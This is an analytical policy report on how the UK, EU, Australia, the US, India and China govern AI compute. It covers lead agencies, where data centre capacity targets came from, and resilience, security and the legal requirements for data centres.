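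Australia has also moved the lead towards the head of government. Its Office of AI belongs to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), which is consulting on national standards for large data centres and AI training. PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026) acknowledges that several levels of government share the power to approve data centres, and says the national standards will complement state planning rather than duplicate it.

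That may be hard, judging by the dates. Australia's energy ministers asked for advice on a data centre energy obligation on 8 May 2026, according to *Data centre energy obligation* (2026) by the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which writes the electricity market's rules. The prime minister announced the national framework more than two months later, on 15 July. By early August, New South Wales had published a bill that would let a state minister control access to its grid. *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026* (2026), by the law firm Mallesons, also reports that Chris Bowen, the federal energy minister, warned that the Commonwealth would use all its powers, including legislation, to meet its goals.

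The prime minister's department has had one clear success. According to Clayton Utz's *Nine governments, one rulebook*, the federal, state and territory leaders all endorsed a single framework, with legislation due in early 2027. An energy or industry ministry would have struggled to get nine heads of government to agree. The agreement could still fail during drafting, because much of the detail is unsettled and the states keep their powers over land.

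The European Commission faces the same difficulty with 27 countries. Under its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, the Commission would designate strategic data centre projects and monitor progress across the Union. Article 7 would require each member state to have a national strategy, and Article 12 would require single information points. An information point can save a developer from having to find out which office handles which permit, but by itself it is weaker than one office that issues them all.

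Monitoring would build on the yearly review of the EU's digital targets, which now tracks edge nodes (small computing sites close to users) but not progress on data centre capacity. Member states would also have to assess which public services need protection from foreign control. Under the proposal, the EU would measure progress and choose the favoured projects, while national governments would handle most of the delivery. The Commission sent the proposal to the Council, where the member governments sit, in June 2026. Its duties will not be binding until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a text.

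No single body leads in the United States, and only the White House coordinates the federal agencies involved. In a July 2025 executive order on data centre permits, President Trump told the Commerce Department to arrange financial support for large projects, the Environmental Protection Agency to ease its permit rules, and the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to offer federal land. The order also gave a role to the Permitting Council, a small agency that tracks approvals for big infrastructure projects. Commerce separately controls chip exports. State regulators oversee most local electricity supply, and counties and cities make most land-use decisions.

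India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 as a fixed-term programme under the electronics and IT ministry, with a dedicated team and its own budget of about 104 billion rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years. Private companies supply the GPUs, and the mission pays up to 40% of the cost for approved users. By late 2025 it offered more than 38,000 GPUs. The mission is well suited to allocating compute because it knows who applies and what they pay, but it has no authority over land or electricity, which are largely matters for state governments and power companies.

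China comes closest to having a single planner. In 2022 its state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, worked with three other bodies to launch "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a scheme that steers data centres to eight hubs, several of them in western provinces with plentiful energy. Since 2023 the National Data Administration, which the commission oversees, has coordinated much of the work. The planners can cover energy, land and networks in one document, which British and Australian ministers are trying to do by committee.

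### The case for a single lead

A data centre needs several permissions, and any one of them can stop it. Suppose a project needs four, and each has a 90% chance of arriving on time. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them do is:

0.9⁴ = 0.66

A lead agency can spot a slow permission early and press whoever is responsible for it. It can also settle conflicts that no participant has a reason to settle, such as two demand forecasts that disagree. And it gives Parliament and the public one body to blame when things go wrong, which is harder to find when six departments share the responsibility.

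By the same calculation, if the new lead becomes a fifth body whose approval the project needs, the chance falls to 0.9⁵, or 59%. A lead helps only if it can change what the other bodies do or if it replaces one of them.

These countries' experience offers only modest support for a single lead agency. The best case for one is Britain's public research computing, which reviewers in 2021 and 2023 and ministers in 2025 all found fragmented. Yet the United States has no lead agency and is building far more capacity than any other country, helped by cheaper power and plentiful private money. In China, strong central planning did not prevent waste. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many new data centres were running at only 20–30% of capacity after local governments had rushed to build them. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of institutions, because the countries differ in many other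 ways. They do suggest that a lead agency matters less for how much gets built than for whether the result is what the government wanted.

Keeping the same lead department may matter as much as choosing the right one, because a developer negotiating a site that will take five years to build needs the office it deals with to last that long. Britain placed AI in one department in 2023 and moved it out in 2026. Officials who had learned how the energy regulator worked had to settle into new departments, while the 2030 date did not change. Dunlop's complaint applies whichever arrangement is better in principle.

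### Whether the promoter should also be the regulator

Most of the bodies above exist to get data centres built. Several would also decide whether a builder deserves support or has kept its commitments. An agency with both tasks has a conflict of interest, because each failure it exposes counts against its own record of promoting data centres.

The US Atomic Energy Commission is the standard example of an agency that both promoted and regulated an industry. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required it to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and to protect the public from the hazards of those stations. In 1961 the commission separated its regulatory staff from the rest, but both groups still reported to the same commissioners. Doubts about this arrangement grew as orders for reactors multiplied. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission was failing to apply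 the new environmental law properly. At public hearings that began the next year, experts from the commission's own laboratories questioned its rules for emergency cooling systems, which are meant to prevent meltdowns.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and gave research and promotion to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy three years later.

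Separating the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion did not end disagreement about the regulator's priorities. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry led by John Kemeny found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator. Its staff had come from the old agency and kept their habits. Later critics made the opposite complaint, that an agency responsible only for safety had no reason to consider the effects of delay. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to add efficiency to its mission statement, and a 2025 executive order called for decisions on new reactors within 18 months. It is hard to say how much the split slowed construction, because reactor orders collapsed in the mid-1970s, when growth in electricity demand had slowed and borrowing had become expensive.

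The conflict is milder for compute than for nuclear power, because a data centre that fails harms its customers but does not contaminate the surrounding area. Most countries also have independent regulators for electricity and communications, and a new lead agency need not take over their work. In Britain, for example, the control centre cannot waive a rule that Ofgem enforces.

The conflict is sharper for promises that no existing regulator covers, and Britain shows why. Suppose a strategic site of 500 MW breaks its promises on security or on access for public services. Measured against the gap between today's 2 GW and the 6 GW goal, withdrawing support could cost the government as much as an eighth of what it still has to build:

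0.5 GW ÷ (6 GW − 2 GW) = 12.5%

The minister who chairs the control centre would have to explain that loss, while few people would notice a broken promise. Bot Mutiny found no penalty or enforcement mechanism in the Covenant. Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a campaign group, told Alexander that the Covenant was "completely lacking in teeth". Her group opposes many of the projects, but the Covenant's text supports this criticism.

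Australia may have an example of the conflict. *Six weeks after Albanese pledged renewable-powered data centres* (George, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made an exception to his policy on new renewable energy within six weeks of declaring it. The article comes from an outlet of the Australia Institute, a think tank that campaigns on climate. Albanese broke no law, since the legislation is still to come, and an exception can be justified. But outsiders have trouble telling a justified exception from a favour when the office that grants it also wants the investment.

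Britain's July reorganisation created a related problem for AI models. The Cabinet Office now houses AI strategy, the drive to get the civil service using AI, and the AI Security Institute, which evaluates models. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, the institute has no licensing power. But DSIT had written a year earlier that the institute needed to operate independently, and the institute's findings could embarrass colleagues who are promoting AI.

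There is a reasonable argument for keeping both roles together. The people who negotiate a deal know what the company promised and why, and they control the next permit or payment it wants. A separate inspector starts with less information and may have nothing to withhold. Separation also costs money and takes time, as it did in 1974.

A government can keep most of these advantages if the lead agency makes the bargain while another body checks that it is kept and publishes the results. The verifier needs access to the contract and the site, and a budget that doesn't depend on how much gets built. In Britain, Ofgem could check commitments on power, and Ofcom could check those on security if Parliament gives it that role. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, could review whether the control centre followed its own criteria. Each body would need specific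 commitments or criteria to check against, and the centre has not yet published its criteria.

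## Capacity targets and how they are set

Most national plans now contain a number for compute capacity, usually in megawatts or gigawatts. Some of these numbers are forecasts of need, some are targets for building, and some are promises of access, but journalists tend to call them all targets.

A forecast of need estimates how much compute a country will want by a certain date, but commits nobody to providing it. A building target commits a government to getting a certain amount of capacity built, whoever pays for it. A promise of access commits the government to obtaining compute for particular users, which may come from existing machines.

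### The current figures by kind

| Figure | Kind | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UK: 6 GW of data centres | Forecast of need | 2030 |
| UK: 420 "AI exaFLOPS" of public compute | Target for building | 2030 |
| EU: three times today's 12.4 GW | Target for building, not binding | Between 2030 and 2033 |
| Canada: 500 MW for Canadian AI companies | Promise of access | None given |
| India: 10,000 GPUs, later 38,000 | Promise of access | Exceeded by late 2025 |
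| China: 300 exaFLOPS | Target for building | 2025 |

Britain's best-known capacity figure is a forecast of need. In its 2025 roadmap, DSIT forecast that "the UK will need at least 6GW", and HM Treasury wrote in October 2026 that protecting the national interest "will require" it. Neither department committed to getting that capacity built. The government's building goals are smaller. DSIT wanted a group of AI Growth Zones that could each serve at least 500 MW by 2030, with at least one above 1 GW. Clark and colleagues count five zones so far. If one reached 1 GW and the other four reached 500 MW each, their combined capacity would be 3 GW, half of the 6 GW forecast.

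The public compute target is firmer, because the government is paying for it. DSIT plans to spend over £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource, a set of computers for researchers and small companies, from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS (one exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second). Bristol's Isambard-AI, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, provides nearly all of the current 21, so reaching 420 would take about 109,000 chips of that type.

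Canada has promised compute specifically for Canadian AI companies. Josh Scott reports in the Canadian technology news site BetaKit that the government will use guarantees and advance purchases to help these companies "access" 500 MW of sovereign compute, possibly spread over several projects. Boston Consulting Group estimates that the whole country has about 300 MW of AI capacity today. The telecoms company Bell plans a 1.2 GW site in Saskatchewan, more than twice the promised amount. But data centre developers prefer customers with strong credit, who are often foreign, so Canada could build far more than 500 MW and still break its promise if the new sites sold their computing time to other customers. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister, considers 500 MW a lot for now but perhaps a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029.

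India's national mission also promised access, setting out in 2024 to offer users at least 10,000 GPUs. In 2023, China's industry ministry and five other bodies set a building target of more than 300 exaFLOPS by 2025, with 35% of it for AI. This total can't be compared directly with Britain's 2030 figure, which is nominally higher for public machines alone. The British figure counts fast, low-precision arithmetic, while Chinese officials have generally counted slower 32-bit arithmetic.

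### Where Britain's 6 GW came from

Most of the projections in DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2025), published with the roadmap, are by the consultancy McKinsey. McKinsey modelled three levels of demand for 2030, from 5.1 to 8.5 GW. The middle one is 6.3 GW, up from 1.8 GW in 2024. DSIT called this preliminary analysis and not "an agreed government forecast", but the word "forecast" appears in the roadmap without that warning.

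McKinsey built the total from several parts:

- **Business use:** how much each industry would spend on generative AI, converted into power using the running cost per watt.
- **Consumer use:** how often people would use a chatbot each day, multiplied by the compute each exchange takes.
- **Training:** what developers such as OpenAI had spent, extended along past growth rates.
- **Ordinary computing:** worldwide shipments of conventional processors.

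The weak points are the guesses about how quickly people will adopt AI and how much power each use will take. The highest scenario is only 1.7 times the lowest, but DSIT notes that the energy used per ChatGPT prompt has fallen tenfold since 2023, so the uncertainty is probably much wider than the range of the three scenarios.

The 6.3 GW covers all computing, which helps to explain a disagreement between official documents. The Treasury refers to 6 GW of "AI data centre capacity", while Clark and colleagues refer to around 6 GW of data centre capacity of any sort. The roadmap's own phrase, "AI-capable", sits between the two, since a building fit for AI can also run a payroll. McKinsey put AI at a third of demand in 2024, which leaves 1.2 GW for ordinary computing, and expected ordinary computing to grow by about 6% a year:

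Ordinary computing in 2030 = 1.2 GW × 1.06⁶ = 1.7 GW

AI in 2030 = 6.3 GW − 1.7 GW = 4.6 GW

The simplest explanation is that officials rounded 6.3 GW down to 6, and that the figure for all data centres was later presented as one for AI. Alternatively, the 6 GW may be the total power use of AI sites. McKinsey measured only computing equipment, and 4.6 GW of AI equipment at a PUE of 1.3 would draw 6 GW from the grid. The Treasury's wording would then be correct for whole sites. DSIT has not published how it got from McKinsey's figures to its own, so neither explanation can be confirmed.

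The growth required depends on whether the 6 GW target covers all capacity or only AI capacity. Tripling total capacity from 2 GW to 6 GW would have required growth of 25% a year over the five years from 2025, and now requires 32% a year over the remaining four. In McKinsey's medium supply scenario, however, AI capacity was only 0.5 GW in 2025. Reaching 6 GW from there is a twelvefold increase, or 64% a year for five years. DSIT's description of 6 GW as "a threefold increase" compares future AI-capable capacity with present capacity of every kind.

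Current British capacity is uncertain. Computer Weekly puts it at about 1.6 GW, and Oxford Economics' *The UK’s data centre boom* puts it at 2.9 GW. Reaching 6 GW in four years would require growth of 39% a year from the first figure or 20% from the second. Official statistics cannot settle the difference, because data centres have no industrial classification of their own and the Office for National Statistics cannot yet identify them separately in the national accounts.

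DSIT also warned of a "compute gap" of up to 5 GW by 2030. That figure is the difference between McKinsey's highest demand forecast and the 3.3 GW of supply it expected without intervention. McKinsey thought medium demand with the same supply was likely, which would leave a gap of 3 GW. It also modelled a medium level of supply, in which grid connection delays end but high power costs and slow planning remain. Supply in that scenario reaches 5.3 GW in 2030, so if the model is right, faster connections could cut the 3 GW gap to 1 GW.

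The model includes work that could run abroad, so not all of this demand has to be met in Britain. DSIT concluded that existing data centres already meet "sovereign demand", meaning work that has to stay in the country. However, the total leaves out any large growth in training frontier models. The forecast is best read as an estimate of how much computing British users will want, wherever the machines are.

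### How the EU arrived at tripling

The European Commission announced in April 2025 that it wanted to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The underlying figures are in its *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) for the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. A group of consultancies led by Technopolis estimated that the EU had 12.4 GW in 2025, almost 3 GW less than it needed. Tripling that capacity would bring it to about 37 GW.

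Without new policy, the consultants expected capacity to grow by 12% a year, to about 42 GW in 2036, and demand to grow by 13%. The gap between them would reach 19 GW in the central scenario, 12 GW in the low one and 23 GW in the high one.

At 12% a year, capacity would triple without the policy in just under ten years, or around 2035. The policy would therefore bring that forward by a few years, depending on which document's deadline is used. The impact assessment gives 2030. The 2025 announcement implies 2030 to 2032. The European Commission repeated "five-to-seven years" in its June 2026 proposal, which implies 2031 to 2033. The table applies the consultants' growth rates to each year, starting from 12.4 GW of capacity and 15.4 GW of demand in 2025.

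| Year | Capacity with no new policy | Demand | Capacity if tripled by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 22 GW | 28 GW | 37 GW |
| 2032 | 27 GW | 36 GW | 37 GW |
| 2033 | 31 GW | 41 GW | 37 GW |

If the EU tripled its capacity by 2030, it would have 9 GW more than its own consultants expect it to need, but if tripling took until 2033, it would be 4 GW short. Although real growth will not be this smooth, a target that could produce either a surplus or a shortage is probably more a political round number than the result of a calculation. The Commission does treat tripling as a halfway point and aims to meet the full need by 2035.

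There is reasonable evidence of a present shortage, but little evidence of how large it is. Only 7.4% of space in Europe's main data centre markets is vacant, a record low, and asking prices for small leases have risen by 51% since 2022. The consultants counted commercial sites using an industry directory, their own survey and public information about the big cloud companies. They left out sites that companies run for themselves, including most dedicated supercomputers.

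Outsiders had little chance to test these estimates before the Commission acted on them, because it published its *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (2026) in August, two months after the proposal. The Commission's internal quality reviewers were also slow to approve the impact assessment. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) is its third opinion on the document, and although the opinion is positive, the Board still requested further improvements.

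### What 6 GW would buy

A power figure can be converted into chips and money. Take 6 GW as the power of whole sites, with a PUE of 1.3, the standard that HM Treasury sets for new facilities:

Power for computing equipment = 6 GW ÷ 1.3 = 4.6 GW

A GPU in one of Nvidia's GB200 racks draws up to 1.2 kilowatts. Epoch AI's overheads for the rest of the server (1.53) and for switches and management machines (1.14) bring the total for each GPU to:

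1.2 kW × 1.53 × 1.14 = 2.1 kW

The 4.6 GW would then run about 2.2 million GPUs. That is about 5.7 million H100-equivalents with as much compute per gigawatt as OpenAI's site in Abilene, or 3.6 million with as much as Amazon's site in New Carlisle.

DSIT used a more generous rule, that 1 GW can run about a million high-end GPUs. This allows 1 kW for each GPU and no power for anything else in the building. With Epoch AI's overheads for servers and switches, 1 GW of computing equipment runs about 570,000 such GPUs.

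At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, 4.6 GW would cost about $175 billion. Servers and networks would account for $120 billion of that, and replacing them every five years would cost $24 billion a year. The British government has committed up to £2 billion to public compute by 2030. DSIT cites £44 billion of private investment in AI data centres over the year to July 2025, which would cover about a third of the total if companies spent all of it. Almost all of the 6 GW therefore depends on private companies choosing to build in Britain.

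The same is true of the EU on a larger scale. Tripling its capacity means adding about 25 GW. If all of the new capacity were AI computing equipment, it would cost around $940 billion. The actual cost would be lower, because much of it would do ordinary work on cheaper equipment.

### The record of past targets

Edinburgh's national supercomputer shows how a capacity target without a budget can slip and become vaguer. The 2023 plan was for an exascale machine, one capable of a billion billion high-precision operations per second, with installation starting in 2025. The project was cancelled in 2024 and revived in 2025, and DSIT now expects the machine in 2027. DSIT is also less specific about its size, projecting a capacity that would rank among the top five supercomputers of 2025. The fifth-ranked machine in the June 2025 list reached a little over half an exaFLOPS, so the new one could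 meet that description without being exascale.

The EU's AI gigafactories have funding but are behind schedule. The Commission announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025, and by June companies had expressed interest in building 76 gigafactories. The formal call for bids was planned by the end of that year but moved into 2026 because the EU first had to change the law governing its joint supercomputing body. Five gigafactories with 100,000 of today's GPUs each would together need about 1 GW for their equipment, or 4% of what the EU must add to triple its capacity. They might not be included in the total if the Commission keeps using its consultants' method, which leaves out most dedicated supercomputers.

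China built data centres easily but struggled to find users for them, and many new sites were running at 20–30% of capacity in 2025. At 25%, four data centres do the work of one that is fully used, but local officials get credit for all four if the target is for installed computing power.

India's programme passed its original goal within two years, the best record of the group. This was also the easiest kind of goal to meet, because the government subsidised GPUs that private companies supplied and did not have to wait for a new power line or building. The scale is also modest, since all 38,000 GPUs would need only about 80 MW even if they were of the latest type.

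Britain has four years left to meet its 6 GW target, but independent estimates suggest it will fall short on current plans. NESO, the grid operator, told a parliamentary committee that it expected around 5.2 GW of connected data centre capacity by 2030. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* estimated 4.9 GW from the planning status of individual projects. Both totals include data centres of every kind. Britain would reach more than 80% of the target if it also covers all data centres, but roughly half if it covers AI alone, because about 2 GW of the total would be used for ordinary computing.

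Planned projects are a poor guide to how much capacity will be built. Computer Weekly counts just over 8 GW in planning or under construction, and Oxford Economics expects announced projects to add 6.2 GW by 2030. NESO has received requests to connect more than 70 GW, about 13 times what it expects to be connected by 2030. Many developers apply in several places for one project or before they have a customer.

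Connected capacity also overstates how much computing takes place. NESO expects data centres to use just over 20 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, an average of 2.3 GW, or 44% of the 5.2 GW connected. New sites take years to fill with equipment, and NESO lists this slow start among its main uncertainties. Britain could therefore reach 6 GW of connected capacity in 2030 with more than half of it unused.

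### What a power target leaves out

A target in gigawatts doesn't account for the quality of the chips, and it can also fail to reflect improvements in efficiency. If operators cut their PUE from 1.3 to 1.1, a 6 GW total would supply 5.5 GW of computing equipment instead of 4.6 GW, an 18% increase that would not count towards the target. A country that kept its old, inefficient data centres open would score better on gigawatts alone than one that replaced them with smaller ones doing the same work.

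The capacity target also omits use and ownership, so the EU could triple its capacity and be no less dependent on American companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google will account for 65% of European demand for data centres by 2028, according to the impact assessment. They often lease new space in data centres that other companies operate. The European Commission set separate goals to address this dependence by 2035. It wants European cloud and AI providers to raise their share of the European market from 15% to 30%, and every highly critical public service that uses the cloud to run on a sovereign service. These goals are harder to achieve than a building target, but they more directly address what European governments say they fear.

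A capacity total doesn't show where the capacity is. Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland have 65% of the EU's data centre market. Ireland's data centres used 22% of the country's electricity in 2025, and the grid operator has in effect stopped accepting new ones in Dublin. Another gigawatt in Ireland would count as much towards the EU's aim as one in Poland or Greece, but it would add to the strain on the Irish grid.

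None of the headline figures include security. A site with weak protection against theft or sabotage adds as much capacity as a well-guarded one, and it may be cheaper and quicker to build. A government under pressure to meet a capacity target by 2030 therefore has a reason to be lenient about security.

Network companies need a figure in megawatts to plan the grid. Problems arise when ministers also use that figure to measure sovereignty or success in AI.

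### How Article 15 would monitor the gap

The European Commission considered writing a capacity target into EU law. One option in the impact assessment would have set a figure in megawatts for member states to reach collectively by 2035, with an annual progress report. The Commission's preferred choice included the package of measures containing this option, according to its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026). The proposed Act has no such figure. The aim of tripling capacity appears in the explanatory memorandum, which is not legally binding.

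Article 15 of the proposal kept the monitoring without the target. It would require the Commission to identify and monitor:

- the compute capacity available in the EU, including small sites close to users;
- the volume of demand for data centre capacity;
- the size of the gap between them, and areas with too little capacity.

The last item could affect where companies build. Member states could turn the underserved areas into acceleration zones, where permits are quicker. Under Article 14, a project that relieves a major shortage in such an area and contributes significantly to the local economy meets one of the five criteria for a strategic project, and it needs to meet two. Governments and developers would thus have a reason to persuade the Commission that their region was short of compute.

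The method therefore matters, but Article 15 does not provide one. It sets no unit, so the Commission could count megawatts, chips or operations per second. Nor does it specify how to measure demand, which is the hardest part. Britain's 70 GW of connection requests show how misleading applications can be, and a survey of the capacity companies want is not much better unless it also covers what they would pay. The article also does not address who owns or uses the capacity.

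There is a fair case for monitoring without a target. The consultants' estimates of the 2036 gap range from 12 to 23 GW, and any target fixed in 2026 could prove badly wrong by 2035. Regular measurement can follow changes in technology and demand. A collective target would also have been hard to enforce, since no single country would have been responsible for missing it.

The drawback is that nobody is accountable for the result. The Commission would review the law five years after it took effect. If it took effect in 2027, the review would come in 2032, two years after the earliest of the dates for tripling. The gap could also shrink even if nobody built anything. If high prices drove European companies to rent their computing in the United States, demand for European data centres would fall, and the Commission would record a smaller gap.

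## What resilience and security mean for compute

A figure in gigawatts does not show whether a data centre would keep running in a heatwave or whether a thief could copy the models stored there. Governments usually address these risks by asking builders for "resilience" and "security" (protection against theft, sabotage and intrusion). Inspectors cannot check for either in general, so a useful condition has to name a measurable result.

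### Six outcomes and their measures

| Outcome | Possible measure | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| The facility keeps running | Hours to restore service, shown in a full test | The sector regulator |
| The site does not upset the power grid | Megawatts that stay connected through a dip in voltage | The grid operator |
| Data and model weights stay secret | A security level, tested by hired attackers | Independent testers, with the national cyber agency |
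| The site can get chips and parts | Months of full operation from spares held in the country | An auditor who counts the stock |
| No foreign government can stop the service or read the data | An audited assurance level; days that local staff can run the site alone | An accredited auditor |
| Essential services come first in a shortage | Hours to hand reserved machines to a hospital | The public body that holds the reservation |

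Engineers describe continuity with two numbers. The recovery time is how long a service stays down, and the recovery point is how much recent data it loses. Contracts more often promise availability, the share of the year for which a service runs. A promise of 99.99% allows less than an hour of downtime:

8,760 hours × 0.0001 = 0.88 hours, or 53 minutes a year

Availability is a good measure of how a site handles ordinary faults, but a site can meet its availability target for years before a fire closes it for a month. A recovery time the operator has demonstrated is better evidence of how the site would cope with a disaster.

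How fast a site needs to recover from an outage depends on the work it does. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they might lose an hour or two of computing in a power cut. A hospital can't go that long without its records system. Diesel backup for every megawatt of a training site would be expensive and protect few people.

A data centre can protect its own customers and still endanger the grid. On 10 July 2024, a faulty power line in northern Virginia caused six brief voltage dips within about a minute and a half. About 60 data centres switched to backup power, cutting demand on the grid by 1,500 MW, equal to three-quarters of the combined capacity of the UK's data centres. Voltage rose, and grid operators had to bring it down. Many of the sites had controls that disconnect them from the grid after three dips in a minute, and staff then had to reconnect them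 by hand. A grid operator can set a rule for how many dips a site must stay connected through, and use its own instruments to check whether the site complies.

Model weights need a different kind of protection because they are a file, and a thief who copies a file need not interrupt anything. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, it could leave the building in minutes:

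8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds, or 13 minutes

If the operator limited outgoing traffic from those machines to 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take nine days, giving someone a chance to notice. Text answers are small enough to send within that limit. In 2024 the research institute RAND proposed five security levels for model weights. The lowest protects against amateurs and the highest against the most capable states. Such a scale is useful in a contract, though a failed break-in shows only that one team failed.

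Spare parts are easier to count. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days:

220 ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) = 9.1% a year

At that rate, a country that wanted to keep 10,000 GPUs running through a two-year embargo would need about 1,800 spares. The real number is probably lower, since technicians can restart or repair some failed chips.

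Britain's emergency plan for power shortages lets sites such as major hospitals apply for protection from planned cuts. To give some users similar priority in a compute shortage, a government would have to decide in advance which users come first and which machines they would get.

### Three failures

On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving batteries away from the servers. The fire burned for about 22 hours and destroyed 96 systems. Officials switched off hundreds more because the cooling had failed. By the government's final count, 709 systems went down, including those for postal banking and digital identity cards. Two weeks later, only about a third were working again.

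The fire also destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, which had no copy elsewhere because the storage system was too large for the agency's backup arrangements. After a 2022 fire at another data centre took down KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service, the head of the agency said government systems could recover within three hours, though nobody had demonstrated this.

A software fault, not physical damage, caused Amazon's cloud failure of 20 October 2025. Two automated programs were updating the internet address of a database service in northern Virginia. The slower one overwrote a new record with an old one, and a clean-up routine then deleted the old record, leaving the service with no address. Engineers fixed the address in under three hours, but other Amazon services had built up faults and backlogs by then, and full recovery took about 15 hours. The failure affected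 Snapchat, Signal, Lloyds Bank and the British tax authority, among others. Some of Amazon's worldwide functions, such as changes to users' permissions, depended on Virginia, so customers could have trouble even if the data centre they used was working normally.

The clearest example of an attack on data centres came on 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. Cloud companies divide each region into zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that one accident should not stop every zone. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates. Amazon warned customers that repairs would take a long time and advised them to move their work to other regions.

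Ownership and location would have made little difference to two of these failures. The Korean government owned and ran the Daejeon centre on its own soil, and no foreign court or company could interfere with it. A locally owned data centre in the Emirates would have been just as exposed to drones. The Amazon failure is a better argument for domestic control, but Britain needed a service that could run without Virginia, and an American company could build that too.

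### The legal floor in Britain

A condition on a grant or permit adds something only if the law does not already require it. British law requires little so far. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still before Parliament in early December 2026. Ministers introduced it in November 2025 and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's official record, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Lords were due to consider further Commons amendments on 7 December, according to Business Quarter. Even after the bill becomes law, ministers will need secondary legislation to bring the duties on data centres into force.

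According to the government's factsheet, a data centre would be covered if its computing equipment has a rated load of at least 1 MW, or at least 10 MW if a company runs the site solely for its own needs. Fewer than ten of Nvidia's standard racks would reach 1 MW, so almost every AI data centre would qualify. Sites that handle secret or top secret data for the government would be exempt, as would services that the intelligence agencies provide.

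Operators would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to their systems and limit the effect of any incident. They would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours of discovering it and make a fuller report within 72 hours, copying both to the National Cyber Security Centre. They would also have to tell customers who had probably been harmed. The reporting duty would cover near misses too, so that regulators could learn from incidents that stopped short of disaster.

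Ofcom could demand information, enter premises, interview staff and impose daily fines. The bill as introduced allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. These substantial powers relate mainly to continuity, one of the six outcomes. But the "appropriate and proportionate" standard doesn't specify a number of hours. Ofcom would judge operators with the help of a statutory code of practice, and how demanding the duties are will depend on that code and the secondary legislation.

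Members of the Lords have questioned whether megawatts are the right test. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal by Baroness Kidron to cover any data centre, whatever its load, if Ofcom thinks an incident there could seriously affect the economy or daily life. Her point is a good one, because a small site that runs an ambulance service's software can matter more than a large one that trains a chatbot. With a fixed threshold, though, operators know whether the rules cover them.

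The bill is weaker on foreign control. On 16 June, four days after the American order that cut off Anthropic's models, the Commons voted by 255 to 77 against requiring a strategy on reliance on foreign technology (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). Ministers later moved some way in that direction. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the government was considering a power to ban essential services from buying from risky vendors. Such a ban could keep out a supplier that might spy or sabotage, but it would not protect a service that depends on a friendly supplier whose government orders it to stop supplying.

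Theft of model weights could also fall outside the operator's duties, which concern the systems its data centre service relies on. The weights usually belong to a tenant. If an intruder stole them through the tenant's own software, the building and its networks would have worked normally, and the operator might have nothing to report. A government that wants strong protection for weights at British sites will probably have to ask for it separately, for example through the security test in the voluntary Data Centre Covenant.

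### The legal floor in the EU

The EU's equivalent, NIS2, is already law. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to put this directive on the security of network and information systems into national law, and in May 2025 the European Commission was still pursuing 19 that were late. NIS2 applies to most medium-sized and large companies that provide data centre or cloud services. They must manage risks from all hazards, keep backups, plan for disasters and check their suppliers. The reporting deadlines are 24 and 72 hours, as in the British bill, and a final report is due within a month. For the most important companies, the maximum fine under national law must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

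Another EU regulation, from 2024, requires cloud and data centre companies to write and test continuity plans but lets them choose their own recovery times. NIS2 does not treat a company's in-house data centre as a data centre service, so an AI developer that trained models at its own site and sold no cloud services could escape these rules, unless it belonged to another sector on the directive's list. The British bill would cover the same site if its capacity were 10 MW or more.

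The European Commission acknowledges in its proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act that NIS2 covers only technical cybersecurity. A provider can pass every technical test and still have to obey a court or ministry in another country. The four assurance levels in Title IV of the proposal are meant to address that foreign control.

### The four assurance levels

The levels would apply to cloud services that public bodies buy, not to data centres as buildings. A private company could ignore them unless the Commission later extended the rules. The criteria in Annex II are cumulative, so a service at level 3 must also meet those for levels 1 and 2. The short descriptions in the table follow Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*.

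| Level | What it requires | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU | The provider's own declaration |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from non-EU countries | Independent audit, reviewed every year |
| 3 | Ownership, control and staff in the EU | Independent audit, reviewed every year |
| 4 | Full transparency and control of the supply chain, with no foreign interference | Independent audit, reviewed every year |

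A provider would apply to the authority in the country of its head office. That authority would have 60 days to assess the evidence, and the other member states would then have 60 days to object. If they could not agree, the Commission could decide. For small and medium-sized companies at level 1, a declaration would automatically be valid across the EU, without an official checking it first.

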